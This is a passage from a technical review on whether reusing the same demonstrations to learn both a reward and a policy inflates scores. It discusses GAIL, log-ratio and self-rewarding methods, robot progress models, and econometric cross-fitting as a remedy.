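$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} + \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

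The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with the horizon. The second is the loss from planning less far ahead than the expert. The bound explains why an intermediate horizon might be best, but it is too loose to show which one. If the true discount factor is 0.99, no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$, yet the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$ for a learner that uses 0.9.

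The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of small grid world, with 10 random environments of each kind and a computed expert whose true discount factor was 0.99. They fitted rewards to 80% of the demonstrated state-action pairs, using 20 discount factors, and kept the factor whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the other 20%. They then counted the states in which a policy chose a different action from the expert.

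The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. Policies chosen by cross-validation were nearly as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the expert. As the number of demonstrations grew, the best horizon first shortened and then lengthened again. It was long when data were very scarce because planning ahead helped fill in unseen states.

This is evidence of overfitting in a small sample, and it shows that held-out data can help choose a better reward. The experiment didn't test reuse, because the policy came entirely from the learned reward and there was no second set of policy demonstrations to share or keep separate. The 20% used to choose the horizon also can't serve as a fair final test, since picking the lowest of 20 error counts brings back the winner's curse.

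### Damage from a mismatched reward

A policy cloned from demonstrations often gets worse during further training with a discriminator that uses the same demonstrations. In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) traced this to the discriminator's random initial weights. Early in training, its rewards had little to do with expert behaviour, so the policy lost what it had learned from cloning.

They pretrained policies on a few expert recordings and 1,000 lower-quality ones, then fine-tuned them with GAIL for 10 practice attempts. The scores below are for a simulated one-legged hopper before and after fine-tuning, where 100 is roughly expert performance. DWBC is a weighted form of cloning, and MLIRL is an inverse reinforcement learning method.

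| Expert recordings | DWBC | MLIRL | OLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 → 44 | 52 → 32 | 80 → 90 |
| 3 | 70 → 54 | 66 → 53 | 85 → 91 |
| 5 | 74 → 46 | 76 → 52 | 61 → 99 |
| 10 | 59 → 48 | 82 → 60 | 97 → 105 |
| 30 | 109 → 107 | 99 → 104 | 107 → 108 |

The drops mostly disappeared with 30 expert recordings. The researchers also largely prevented them without changing the expert recordings, by collecting over 100 attempts by each pretrained policy and training the discriminator on them before fine-tuning began. The initial problem was therefore that the reward had learned too little about the policy, rather than that it had overfit to a small shared sample of demonstrations.

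OLLIE avoids the extra attempts by calculating a suitable starting discriminator from quantities computed while pretraining the policy. This ties the reward and the policy even more closely to the same data, yet performance improved. OLLIE's own policy also fine-tuned much worse when it started with a random discriminator.

Sharing demonstrations may still have contributed to a poor result elsewhere in the paper. MLIRL learns a reward along with its policy, and when Yue and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on that reward instead of using GAIL, it did poorly. They attribute this to errors in the reward outside the recorded situations, but they didn't compare it with a reward learned from separate recordings.

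A discriminator also failed to improve on cloning in a driving experiment. In *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019), one person drove once along a simulated track with obstacles. The researchers cloned that drive to start every policy and also used it to build several kinds of reward. The cloned policy averaged a distance of 1,033 without a collision, out of a possible 7,485. Further training with GAIL lowered the average to 795, while further training with the researchers' own reward raised it to 4,825.

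Wang and colleagues' reward stays fixed during training. It comes from a neural network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on the demonstrated situations and actions. The trained network predicts well near the demonstration and poorly elsewhere, so a small prediction error earns a high reward. GAIL's reward kept changing, and its policy often forgot how to avoid an obstacle after an update. They think GAIL overfitted the demonstrated drive.

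With five runs of each method, the difference of 238 between cloning and GAIL has a standard error of about 276, so it does not establish that GAIL made the policy worse. The improvement with the new reward is much clearer, but that method also penalised ending far from demonstrated behaviour, which may explain part of the gain. All the methods reused the same single demonstration, so reuse alone did not prevent a policy from improving greatly.

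### Recent robot reward models

Many recent systems use a progress model, which estimates how much of a task the robot has completed and rewards it for making progress. For example, the 2025 system by Ghasemipour and colleagues trains the policy and its progress estimates on the same dataset. This newer work often uses demonstrations to train both the reward and the policy, and it mostly concerns false rewards for failed attempts.

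*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to improve the prompt for a vision-language model, which then judges the robot's attempts. One of its policy-training algorithms also begins by cloning demonstrations. The researchers collected 20 demonstrations for a task in which a real robot puts a lid on a pot. A prompt has much less room to memorise recordings than a discriminator with millions of weights, so any inflation from sharing demonstrations may be smaller here. Testing that would require judging the same policy with a prompt tuned on different demonstrations.

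*RARM* (2026) needs only one successful demonstration per task as a reference for its reward. It reports that existing reward models often overestimate failed states, so its model rewards forward progress only when it can confidently match the robot's current view to the reference. This should reduce false rewards, but with only one demonstration, none can be held out.

*ProgAgent* (2026) learns progress from expert videos, then trains the reward model to be unconfident about the policy's own attempts to prevent high rewards in unfamiliar situations. This risks repeating the flat reward's mistake, because a policy that is learning well will produce more and more successful attempts, and the reward model is trained to be unconfident about those too.

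*ProgressFlip* (2026) describes an error that inflates a policy's score. The system learns from expert demonstrations and from recordings in which a person takes over to rescue a failing robot. It scores each moment by comparing the camera image with one a fixed number of frames later. If the person takes over in between, the policy gets credit for the rescue. With a gap of 20 frames, for example, a takeover affects the scores of 20 frames. The error does not come from sampling noise and would also appear in new recordings, so the remedy is to separate the policy's actions from the person's rather than to split the recordings at random.

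Poor results in new situations aren't always evidence of a flawed reward. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) trains a progress estimator on deliberately imperfect demonstrations and uses it to reward a policy in simulation. The policy's success rate fell from 67.4% in familiar conditions to 35.3% in unfamiliar ones. With a simple sparse reward, it also fell by about half, from 54.0% to 27.1%, so most of the drop probably comes from the policy or the difficulty of the new conditions.

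*CriticHack* (2026) provides stronger evidence that optimising a learned reward can do harm. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one starting policy in simulation, some on a learned visual reward called Robometer and others on a reward for completing the task. They tested both kinds of policy on a real robot arm in 120 rounds. In 26 rounds, only the Robometer policy failed by handling the wrong object, and in 9 rounds, only the other policy did. This difference of 14 percentage points would be unlikely by chance if the rounds were independent ($p = 0.006$), but they were not entirely independent because there were only three trained policies for each reward.

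Both groups started from the same policy, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward much better than most. However, the overoptimisation it shows can occur without any shared demonstrations. Testing whether sharing makes it worse would have required varying which demonstrations trained the reward.

### Policies that copy their own sample

Inflation also requires the policy to pick up accidental features of its demonstrations. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tested this by training robot policies on independent splits of the data. It measured how close each policy's actions were to its own training split, compared with held-out expert actions. Late in training, the policies' actions moved closer to their own splits relative to the expert actions, while their errors on unseen demonstrations grew.

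This is evidence of the copying assumed in the Gaussian example. But the experiment had no learned reward, so it can't show whether one would have scored the policy higher for the copying.

Copying the sample of demonstrations closely can even be useful. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports on a real robot whose task was always to pick up the same cube in the same workspace. Between 20,000 and 70,000 training steps, the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.30, a usual sign of overfitting. Yet the robot only approached the cube without grasping it at 20,000 steps, and completed the task unaided at 60,000. This was a single pilot session, but it shows why a higher loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't establish that a policy has become worse at the task.

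### The missing experiment

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied only how many of them the reward and the policy shared. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

The experiment would train every reward on 50 demonstrations and every policy on 50, with 0, 25 or 50 demonstrations shared between the two sets. Each model would then have the same amount of data in all three conditions. The experiment would score the cloned policies on the learned rewards, measure their true success, and repeat this with many random draws. Dividing a fixed total of 50 demonstrations between the reward and the policy would also reduce the sharing, but it would leave both with less data.

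The Gaussian example predicts what would happen before reinforcement learning starts. With 100 features and $k$ shared demonstrations, the expected score is

$$1 + \frac{100k}{50^2}$$

The score would be 1 with no shared demonstrations, 2 with 25 shared and 3 with all 50 shared, while the true value would stay at 1. Real rewards and policies would not follow these numbers exactly, but if the score rose with the overlap while true success stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that reuse inflates the score. Training the policy further with reinforcement learning would then show whether the shared errors also make the final policy worse. The 2019 simulated block-lifting task would suit this test because it has human demonstrations, a discriminator known to memorise them and a true reward for checking the result.

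## What happens when the reward is computed from a policy trained on the same demonstrations?

Some methods clone a policy from the demonstrations and then calculate the reward from that policy's probabilities. In reported results, these methods outperform cloning on tests that don't use the learned reward, even though the reward and the policy share every quirk by construction, which seems like the worst case for inflation.

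### The log-ratio reward

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, before it has trained on any demonstrations, and let $\pi_D$ be the policy cloned from the demonstrations $D$. The log-ratio reward is

$$r_D(s,a) = b\,\log\frac{\pi_D(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

where $b$ is a positive number that sets the scale. Actions that cloning made more likely earn a positive reward, and actions that it made less likely earn a negative one. If the starting model gave an answer a 20% chance and the cloned policy gives it 50%, the reward for that answer is $b\log 2.5$, or $0.92b$.

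Reinforcement learning on a learned reward usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose the task is a single choice, such as a whole answer to one prompt, and the penalty also has strength $b$. The penalised score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[b\log\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_0}\right] - b\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = -b\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_D}\right] = -b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)$$

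The starting model cancels out. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the highest possible penalised score is 0, and only the cloned policy reaches it. Perfect reinforcement learning would therefore return exactly the policy that defined the reward. Zeng and colleagues' general solution gives the same result. Under a penalty of strength $b$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/b}$, which here is $\pi_0 \times \pi_D/\pi_0 = \pi_D$.

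This holds whatever the quality of the demonstrations. Without the penalty, the cloned policy's average reward is $b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which is positive whenever cloning changed the policy. Suppose the starting model picks each of two answers half the time, and the ten demonstrations were chosen by coin toss, with seven happening to give the first answer. The cloned policy picks the first answer 70% of the time, and its average reward is $0.08b$. New answers chosen by coin toss would average $-0.09b$ under the same reward.

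Inflation also has a simple form here. Let $\pi_{D'}$ be a policy cloned from a second, independent set of demonstrations. Replacing the reward $r_D$ with $r_{D'}$ changes the first policy's average score by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[r_D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[r_{D'}] = b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_{D'})$$

Inflation is therefore $b$ times the average divergence between two policies cloned from separate samples. It is never negative, and it is small if cloning gives nearly the same policy each time. In one version of the Gaussian example, each policy's behaviour varies normally, with variance 1, around the average of its demonstrations. The average divergence is then $d/n$, so with 100 features and 50 demonstrations, inflation is again 2, in units of $b$.

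### When practice can improve on the clone

The simplest change is a different penalty. With a penalty of strength $c$ towards the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi \ \propto\ \pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_0}\right)^{b/c}$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and cloning raised the probability of the first from 20% to 50%. The best policy raises it to 80% if the penalty strength $c$ is half of $b$, but only to 33% if $c$ is twice $b$. With a weak penalty, the policy therefore moves past the clone, further in the direction that cloning moved it. Penalizing divergence from the clone instead of the starting model, with strength $b$, also gives 80%.

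Extrapolation helps if cloning moved the policy in a good direction but not far enough. It exaggerates noise just as easily. In the coin-toss example, halving the penalty raises the preference for the first answer from 70% to 84%.

In theory, new prompts or situations don't help on their own. In a task with many steps, the penalised score at each step is $-b$ times the divergence from the clone in that situation, so the clone still scores 0, even in situations that nobody demonstrated. But with a weaker penalty, a policy can gain by planning ahead.

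Suppose a robot has drifted somewhere unfamiliar, where the clone and the starting policy both choose at random between two actions. One action leads back to the demonstrated path, where ten more choices remain, and the other ends the attempt. At each of the ten choices, the clone takes the demonstrated action 90% of the time and the starting policy takes it 50% of the time. With the penalty at full strength, the best policy still chooses at random between the first two actions. With half the penalty, each remaining choice multiplies the odds of returning by 1.64, so the best policy returns to the path 99% of the time. The demonstrations didn't include this recovery, but the policy can learn it in practice by trying both actions and finding out where they lead.

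A reward might also help because it is easier to learn than a policy. Recognising that a block is in the air takes less skill than lifting it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why language models often do better when developers train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning than when they fit the policy to the data directly. The advantage is puzzling because the reward model can only lose information from the data, and the policy's own answers add none about what people want.

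If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then training a policy through a reward model provably gives the same policy as training it directly on the data. This theorem concerns human preferences between answers, but a related proof covers demonstrations. SPIN trains a model to prefer each demonstrated answer to one of its own. With a linear loss, its updates are the same on average as those of ordinary fine-tuning.

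Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on summarising text to find out what breaks the equivalence in practice. They found evidence against explanations based only on better regularisation, on sampling from the current policy, or on the reward model's ability to learn from a wider range of data. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it was a gap between generation and verification. Under this hypothesis, when a simple reward can tell good answers from bad ones, the data are enough to find that reward, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

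This argument gives little support to the log-ratio reward, because that reward is exactly as complicated as the policy that defines it. It better supports learning a separate, simpler reward from the same demonstrations, as Wiliński and colleagues did with their eight-feature discriminators.

### Robots that refine a cloned policy

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) calls a reward coherent if the cloned policy is optimal for it. The method clones a policy, computes the log-ratio reward from it and then lets the policy practise. The justification comes from an identity in reinforcement learning. If $\pi_D$ were the best policy for the expert's true reward $r$, under a penalty of strength $b$ towards $\pi_0$, then

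$$b\log\frac{\pi_D(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last two terms don't affect which policy is best, so training on the log ratio would be as good as training on the true reward. However, a policy cloned from a small sample is optimal only for a reward that includes the sample's quirks, and the identity recovers that reward rather than the true one.

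The method also needs the cloned policy to revert to the starting policy in unfamiliar situations, so that the reward there is zero. Ordinary neural networks don't do this reliably, so the policy needs a special final layer. The reward then encourages the robot to return to situations like those in the demonstrations.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations and froze it. They then trained a much smaller policy to imitate demonstrations of the task, used this clone to define the reward, and trained the small policy further through practice. The robot carried out the average of the two models' actions. The penalty during practice pulled the small policy towards the clone but could differ in strength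 from the reward, so the method could improve on the clone.

On six simulated manipulation tasks, the method maintained or improved the performance of π0.5 and reached at least 90% success on five of them. It outperformed reinforcement learning methods that used only a sparse reward for finishing the task. A real robot learned to succeed at a manipulation task with less than 30 minutes of practice.

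Sharing demonstrations has a clear advantage in this system because the coherent reward is consistent with the cloned policy from the start, unlike the untrained discriminators in the OLLIE experiments. Scherer and colleagues report that their method avoids the usual early drop in performance.

The reward's quality still depends on what the clone has learned. When the researchers cloned a small policy that predicted only corrections to π0.5's actions, the resulting reward was poor. They think the policy had learned π0.5's approximation errors instead of the expert's behaviour.

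The simulator determined success, so the test didn't depend on the learned reward. But training also used the simulator's success signal to end attempts, so the improvement did not come from the demonstrations alone. For each task in one of the two benchmark suites, software had generated the 200 demonstrations from only 10 originals. A random split of those 200 would put variants of the same original on both sides.

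### Language models that reward themselves

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the coherent reward to language models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on TULU-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 demonstrations, and scored each new answer by the log ratio of its probabilities under the fine-tuned and pretrained models. They then trained the fine-tuned model on this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using prompts from a different dataset.

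The main reason to reuse the demonstrations here is that good demonstrated answers cost much more to collect than prompts. A small set of demonstrations can set the direction of training, and the model can then train in that direction on many prompts that nobody has answered. The method needs no human preference data and no separate reward model.

With Mistral, the average score over four benchmarks was 30.0 after fine-tuning and 32.4 after PPO. Extending fine-tuning from two passes over the data to six lowered the average to 24.2, so extra passes were not a substitute for PPO. With Llama, accuracy on a test of following precise instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% when the reward came from a publicly available reward model trained on preferences. But on graduate-level science questions where Llama reasoned step by step, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

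Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the fine-tuning and PPO prompts overlapped. Mistral's average improved by 2.5 points with minimal overlap and by 3.0 after they added 9,000 demonstrations on prompts from the second dataset. It improved by 1.9 when they then fine-tuned on 40,000 more examples from the first dataset to dilute the overlap. They conclude that overlap makes the reward more robust, but the gains differ only slightly, and the fine-tuned models also differed in quality. In each version, a single fine-tuned model supplied both the reward and the starting policy, so this comparison can't show what would happen with separate demonstrations.

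In an early version, the researchers rewarded each token as the model wrote it. Nearly every token earned a non-negative reward, and answers kept getting longer. When the cloned policy does the writing, the average log ratio of its tokens against the starting model is a divergence, which cannot be negative. Each additional token therefore tends to add reward, whether or not it improves the answer. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer solved the problem in practice. The total is the same either way, so the fix probably worked by changing how PPO assigned credit to individual tokens.

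Li and colleagues kept token-level rewards in Dense-Path REINFORCE, the method from *Beyond Imitation*. They compared the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning instead of with the original model:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{full}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

This method rewards the changes made during the second half of fine-tuning. The researchers argue that fine-tuning teaches a model which individual tokens are good, as well as how to imitate whole answers. In one example, they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct answer to a question about overtime pay. The reward for the wrong digit fell sharply, while most other tokens' rewards barely changed.

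In one experiment, four pretrained models were fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, then trained with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policies won between 55% and 67% of comparisons against the fine-tuned models, depending on the model and benchmark. They also outperformed SPIN on all three benchmarks for every model.

Extrapolation is the more likely reason for this improvement, since new prompts can't explain it. The policy would be continuing in the direction it took during the second half of fine-tuning. A checkpoint from about halfway through fine-tuning worked best as the comparison model. With no comparison model, the policies mostly did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the reward favoured short answers.

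Li and colleagues prove that a policy's true performance improves if its score on the learned reward rises by more than $2H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any token's reward. For answers of up to 500 tokens, with errors of up to 0.01 per token, the score would have to rise by more than 10 for this guarantee to apply. Any error the reward picks up from a quirk in the demonstrations counts towards $\epsilon$, and training the policy on the same reward doesn't reduce that error.

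### Rewarding resemblance to the demonstrated answer

*GFT* (2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning can be written as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, with extra weight on copies that the model was unlikely to produce. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) replaces this all-or-nothing reward with partial credit. A separate, frozen model turns the generated answer and the demonstrated one into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is close to 1 when the two answers have similar meanings, even if they share few words.

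The researchers used 100,000 demonstrations from each of two datasets and sampled eight answers per prompt. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, after training on the INFINITY dataset with the smaller of two embedding models.

| Model | Fine-tuning | RLSR alone | Fine-tuning, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
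| Qwen 7B | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

Using the demonstrations twice, first to train the initial policy and then to reward it, beat either use alone for all three models, which is some of the best evidence for reuse. But rewarding resemblance to the demonstrations did not teach every skill by itself. An answer can ignore a required format and still mean much the same as the demonstration. On the precise-instructions test, Llama scored 18% before training, 58% after fine-tuning on the other dataset, 21% after RLSR alone and 63% after both.

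The comparison may somewhat overstate RLSR's advantage. Wang and colleagues tuned RLSR's learning rate for each family of models but used a single rate, at least ten times higher, for all the fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning Llama on the second dataset lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65 to 57, while RLSR left it at 65. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have reduced the score less.

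RLSR's embedding model was not trained on these demonstrations, so its features were not chosen from the same sample. But the reward for each prompt still comes from that prompt's own demonstration, so a policy that has memorised the demonstration can get the maximum reward without learning anything that transfers to other prompts.

### How independent the tests were

| Method | Prompts or situations for practice | Final test | Possible remaining link |
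|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer and colleagues | New situations | The simulator's success signal | Training used the same signal to end attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly new prompts | Maths, science and instruction tests, and a judged comparison | GPT-4 wrote 9,000 of the demonstrations in two of the three versions |
| Li and colleagues | The demonstration prompts | Comparisons and scores from judge models | Language models also wrote the demonstrations |
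| Wang and colleagues | The demonstration prompts | 18 standard benchmarks and two judged comparisons | Possible overlap between training and test questions |

None of these tests used the learned reward to score the final policy, so the reported improvements are not inflation in the sense used here. In the judged comparisons, however, the judge model may have similar preferences to the model that wrote the demonstrations, which would raise the scores even without sampling noise. Judges also tend to favour longer answers. After PPO, Mistral's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but its length-corrected rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%. The mathematics and precise-instruction results are more convincing because they don't depend on a judge's preferences.

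The amount of training data is a more serious problem for interpreting the gains. Reinforcement learning shows the policy many answers to each prompt, while fine-tuning usually shows it one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using an automatic check of mathematical answers as the reward. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did not match this. But when Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, the two methods generalised about equally well. Most of those answers were wrong, but including the wrong ones still helped, perhaps because they contained useful intermediate steps.

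The log-ratio methods need a similar control. A researcher could sample as many answers from the cloned policy as reinforcement learning used, then fine-tune on them without any learned reward. Zhang and colleagues' six-pass fine-tuning run is close to this, but it repeats the demonstrated answers instead of sampling new ones. If the control did as well as the full method, the benefit would come from the extra varied text, not the reward.

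### Repeated passes over the demonstrations

Fine-tuning also reuses demonstrations when a model trains on them several times. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied how this affects later reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of language models of up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions to maths problems, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The reward came from an automatic check on the final answer, so the demonstrations shaped only the starting policy.

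More passes over the data generally raised scores after fine-tuning, but not always after reinforcement learning. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, the fine-tuned model's score kept improving for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. In another comparison, eight passes over the same data gave a better fine-tuned model than two, but a worse model after reinforcement learning.

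For Llama 3 8B in one setting, the fine-tuned score explained 43% of the variation in final results. Both scores came from the same seven mathematics benchmarks, with no learned reward, so this isn't evidence of inflation. The fine-tuned score accurately measured what the model could do at that point but was a poor guide to how much it could still learn.

Two other measurements predicted the final results better. One was the model's loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually rose sharply as the number of passes increased. The other was Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@64 matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final score, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

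| Model | Fine-tuned score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss works only for comparing models trained on demonstrations from the same source. When Kang and colleagues compared different selections of training examples, Pass@64 was still a good guide, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the fine-tuned score.

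Repeating the examples too many times caused the damage, but some repetition was useful. With the same computation, two passes over half of the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Overtraining could be more harmful with a log-ratio reward, because the fine-tuned model supplies both the starting policy and the reward. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the automatic check could still correct a model that had memorised its demonstrations, whereas a log-ratio reward would tend to favour the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if fine-tuning overfits, the reward may generalise less well to new prompts. Measuring held-out loss to check for overfitting before reinforcement learning would take little compute, but it requires setting some demonstrations aside before fine-tuning.

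## How can cross-fitting be applied to rewards and policies?

Holding demonstrations out of training gives an independent test but leaves fewer to learn from. Cross-fitting recovers much of that loss. The analyst fits a model on one part of the data, applies it only to another part, and then repeats the process with the parts exchanged. Every observation is used for both fitting and scoring, but no model scores its own training data. Economists and statisticians developed the method to estimate single quantities, such as the effect of a treatment, so it needs some adaptation for rewards and policies.

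### Two sources of bias

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, combined cross-fitting with a second safeguard. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the dose $D$ of a drug affects blood pressure $Y$. Doctors choose the dose partly from a patient's characteristics $X$, which also affect blood pressure directly:

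$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + U, \qquad D = m(X) + V$$

The researcher wants to estimate $\theta$, the effect of the dose. The functions $g$ and $m$ are unknown, and $U$ and $V$ are noise. An obvious approach is to estimate $g$ with machine learning, subtract the estimate $\hat g$ from $Y$, and measure how the remainder varies with $D$.

This can go wrong even if $\hat g$ comes from separate data. Machine learning methods pull their estimates towards simpler functions to keep noise down, so $\hat g$ is off in a systematic way. Because the dose depends on the same characteristics, part of that error ends up in the estimate of $\theta$. The remedy is to predict the dose as well, and to use only the part of it that the characteristics do not predict, $\hat V = D - \hat m(X)$:

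$$\check\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,(Y_i - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i \hat V_i D_i}$$

The systematic error now depends on the error in $\hat g$ multiplied by the error in $\hat m$. If each error is about 0.1, their product is about 0.01. Statisticians call an estimate Neyman-orthogonal if small first-stage errors have almost no effect on it.

Overfitting causes a different bias, which orthogonality does not remove. If $\hat g$ was trained on patient $i$, its error for that patient partly reflects the patient's own noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial $\hat g$ that is almost perfect but absorbs a small share of each training patient's outcome, perhaps 2.5% with 10,000 patients. If $\theta$ is 1 and both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 2.5% too low. The standard error is only 1%, so a 95% confidence interval would contain the true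 effect less than a third of the time.

Cross-fitting removes this second bias. The researcher learns $\hat g$ and $\hat m$ from half of the patients and estimates $\theta$ from the other half, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. In the simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, the bias disappeared and the estimates varied about as much as when every patient was used for both steps.

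In the simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), combining orthogonal estimates with cross-fitting was the most dependable approach. Cross-fitting brought little benefit to estimates that were not orthogonal, and orthogonal estimates often gave unreliable intervals without cross-fitting.

Overfitting bias also depends on sample size. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. In a simple setting with 200 people and no cross-fitting, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time. The network seems to have memorised who received the treatment. With 5,000 people in a harder setting, its bias was below 2% with or without cross-fitting.

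### Choices first, then utilities

Economists have long estimated something very like a policy and a reward from one dataset. In dynamic discrete choice, they observe people making repeated decisions and infer the utilities behind them. A classic example is when to replace a bus engine. The standard model assumes that people choose the action with the best combination of immediate utility $r$, expected future value $v$ and a random element that the researcher cannot see. With a common assumption about that random element, the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$ is

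$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\,r(a,s)+\gamma v(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,r(a',s)+\gamma v(a',s)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used form, leads to the same formula.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller used this relationship to estimate utilities in two stages. The first stage estimates how often people choose each action, which amounts to behaviour cloning. The second infers the utilities from those probabilities, which amounts to inverse reinforcement learning. For example, if managers replace an engine 10% of the time at a certain mileage, keeping it must be worth $\log 9$, or 2.2, more than replacing it.

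Errors in the first stage carry over to the second. With only 20 decisions at that mileage, a researcher might see one replacement or four, which would put the estimated difference at 2.9 or 1.4. There is a 12% chance of seeing no replacements, which would make the estimate infinite. *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) smooths out some of this noise by averaging over similar situations. But the average for each observation includes that observation's own choice, so each choice is still slightly compared with itself, as in the Gaussian example, where this inflated the score.

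Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues (2016), in *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation*, applied both safeguards to this problem. They corrected the second-stage equations to cancel the first-order effect of errors in the choice probabilities, and used cross-fitting to separate the two stages. In simulations, this greatly reduced the bias and brought the coverage of confidence intervals much closer to the stated level. The variance usually rose moderately, though it sometimes fell. *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice* (2018) extended the orthogonal approach to continuous choices and to cases where the data only narrow the utilities to a range.

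This is the closest precedent for demonstrations, because the same recorded choices produce both an estimated policy and an estimated reward. But while a robotics team wants a policy that works, economists mostly want a number, such as the cost of replacing an engine or the effect of banning an option. They judge the method by whether its confidence interval is right.

### Debiased inverse reinforcement learning

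A recent paper brings the two fields together. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of the expert's own policy as a reward:

$$r_0(a,s) = \log \pi_0(a\mid s)$$

Up to a constant, this is the log-ratio reward with a uniformly random starting policy. Under the softmax model above, replacing the expert's true reward with $r_0$ changes every policy's value by the same amount. The difference in value between two policies is therefore correct, as long as the discount factor and environment are those the expert faced.

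Their estimator starts with a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ and adds a correction. For a task with a single step, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ chosen in advance is

$$\hat\psi = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\log\hat\pi(a\mid s_i) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)} - 1\Big]$$

The first part is the score under the learned reward. The rest compares the cloned policy with the expert's actions $a_i$. Longer tasks need a further correction for errors in predicting the future.

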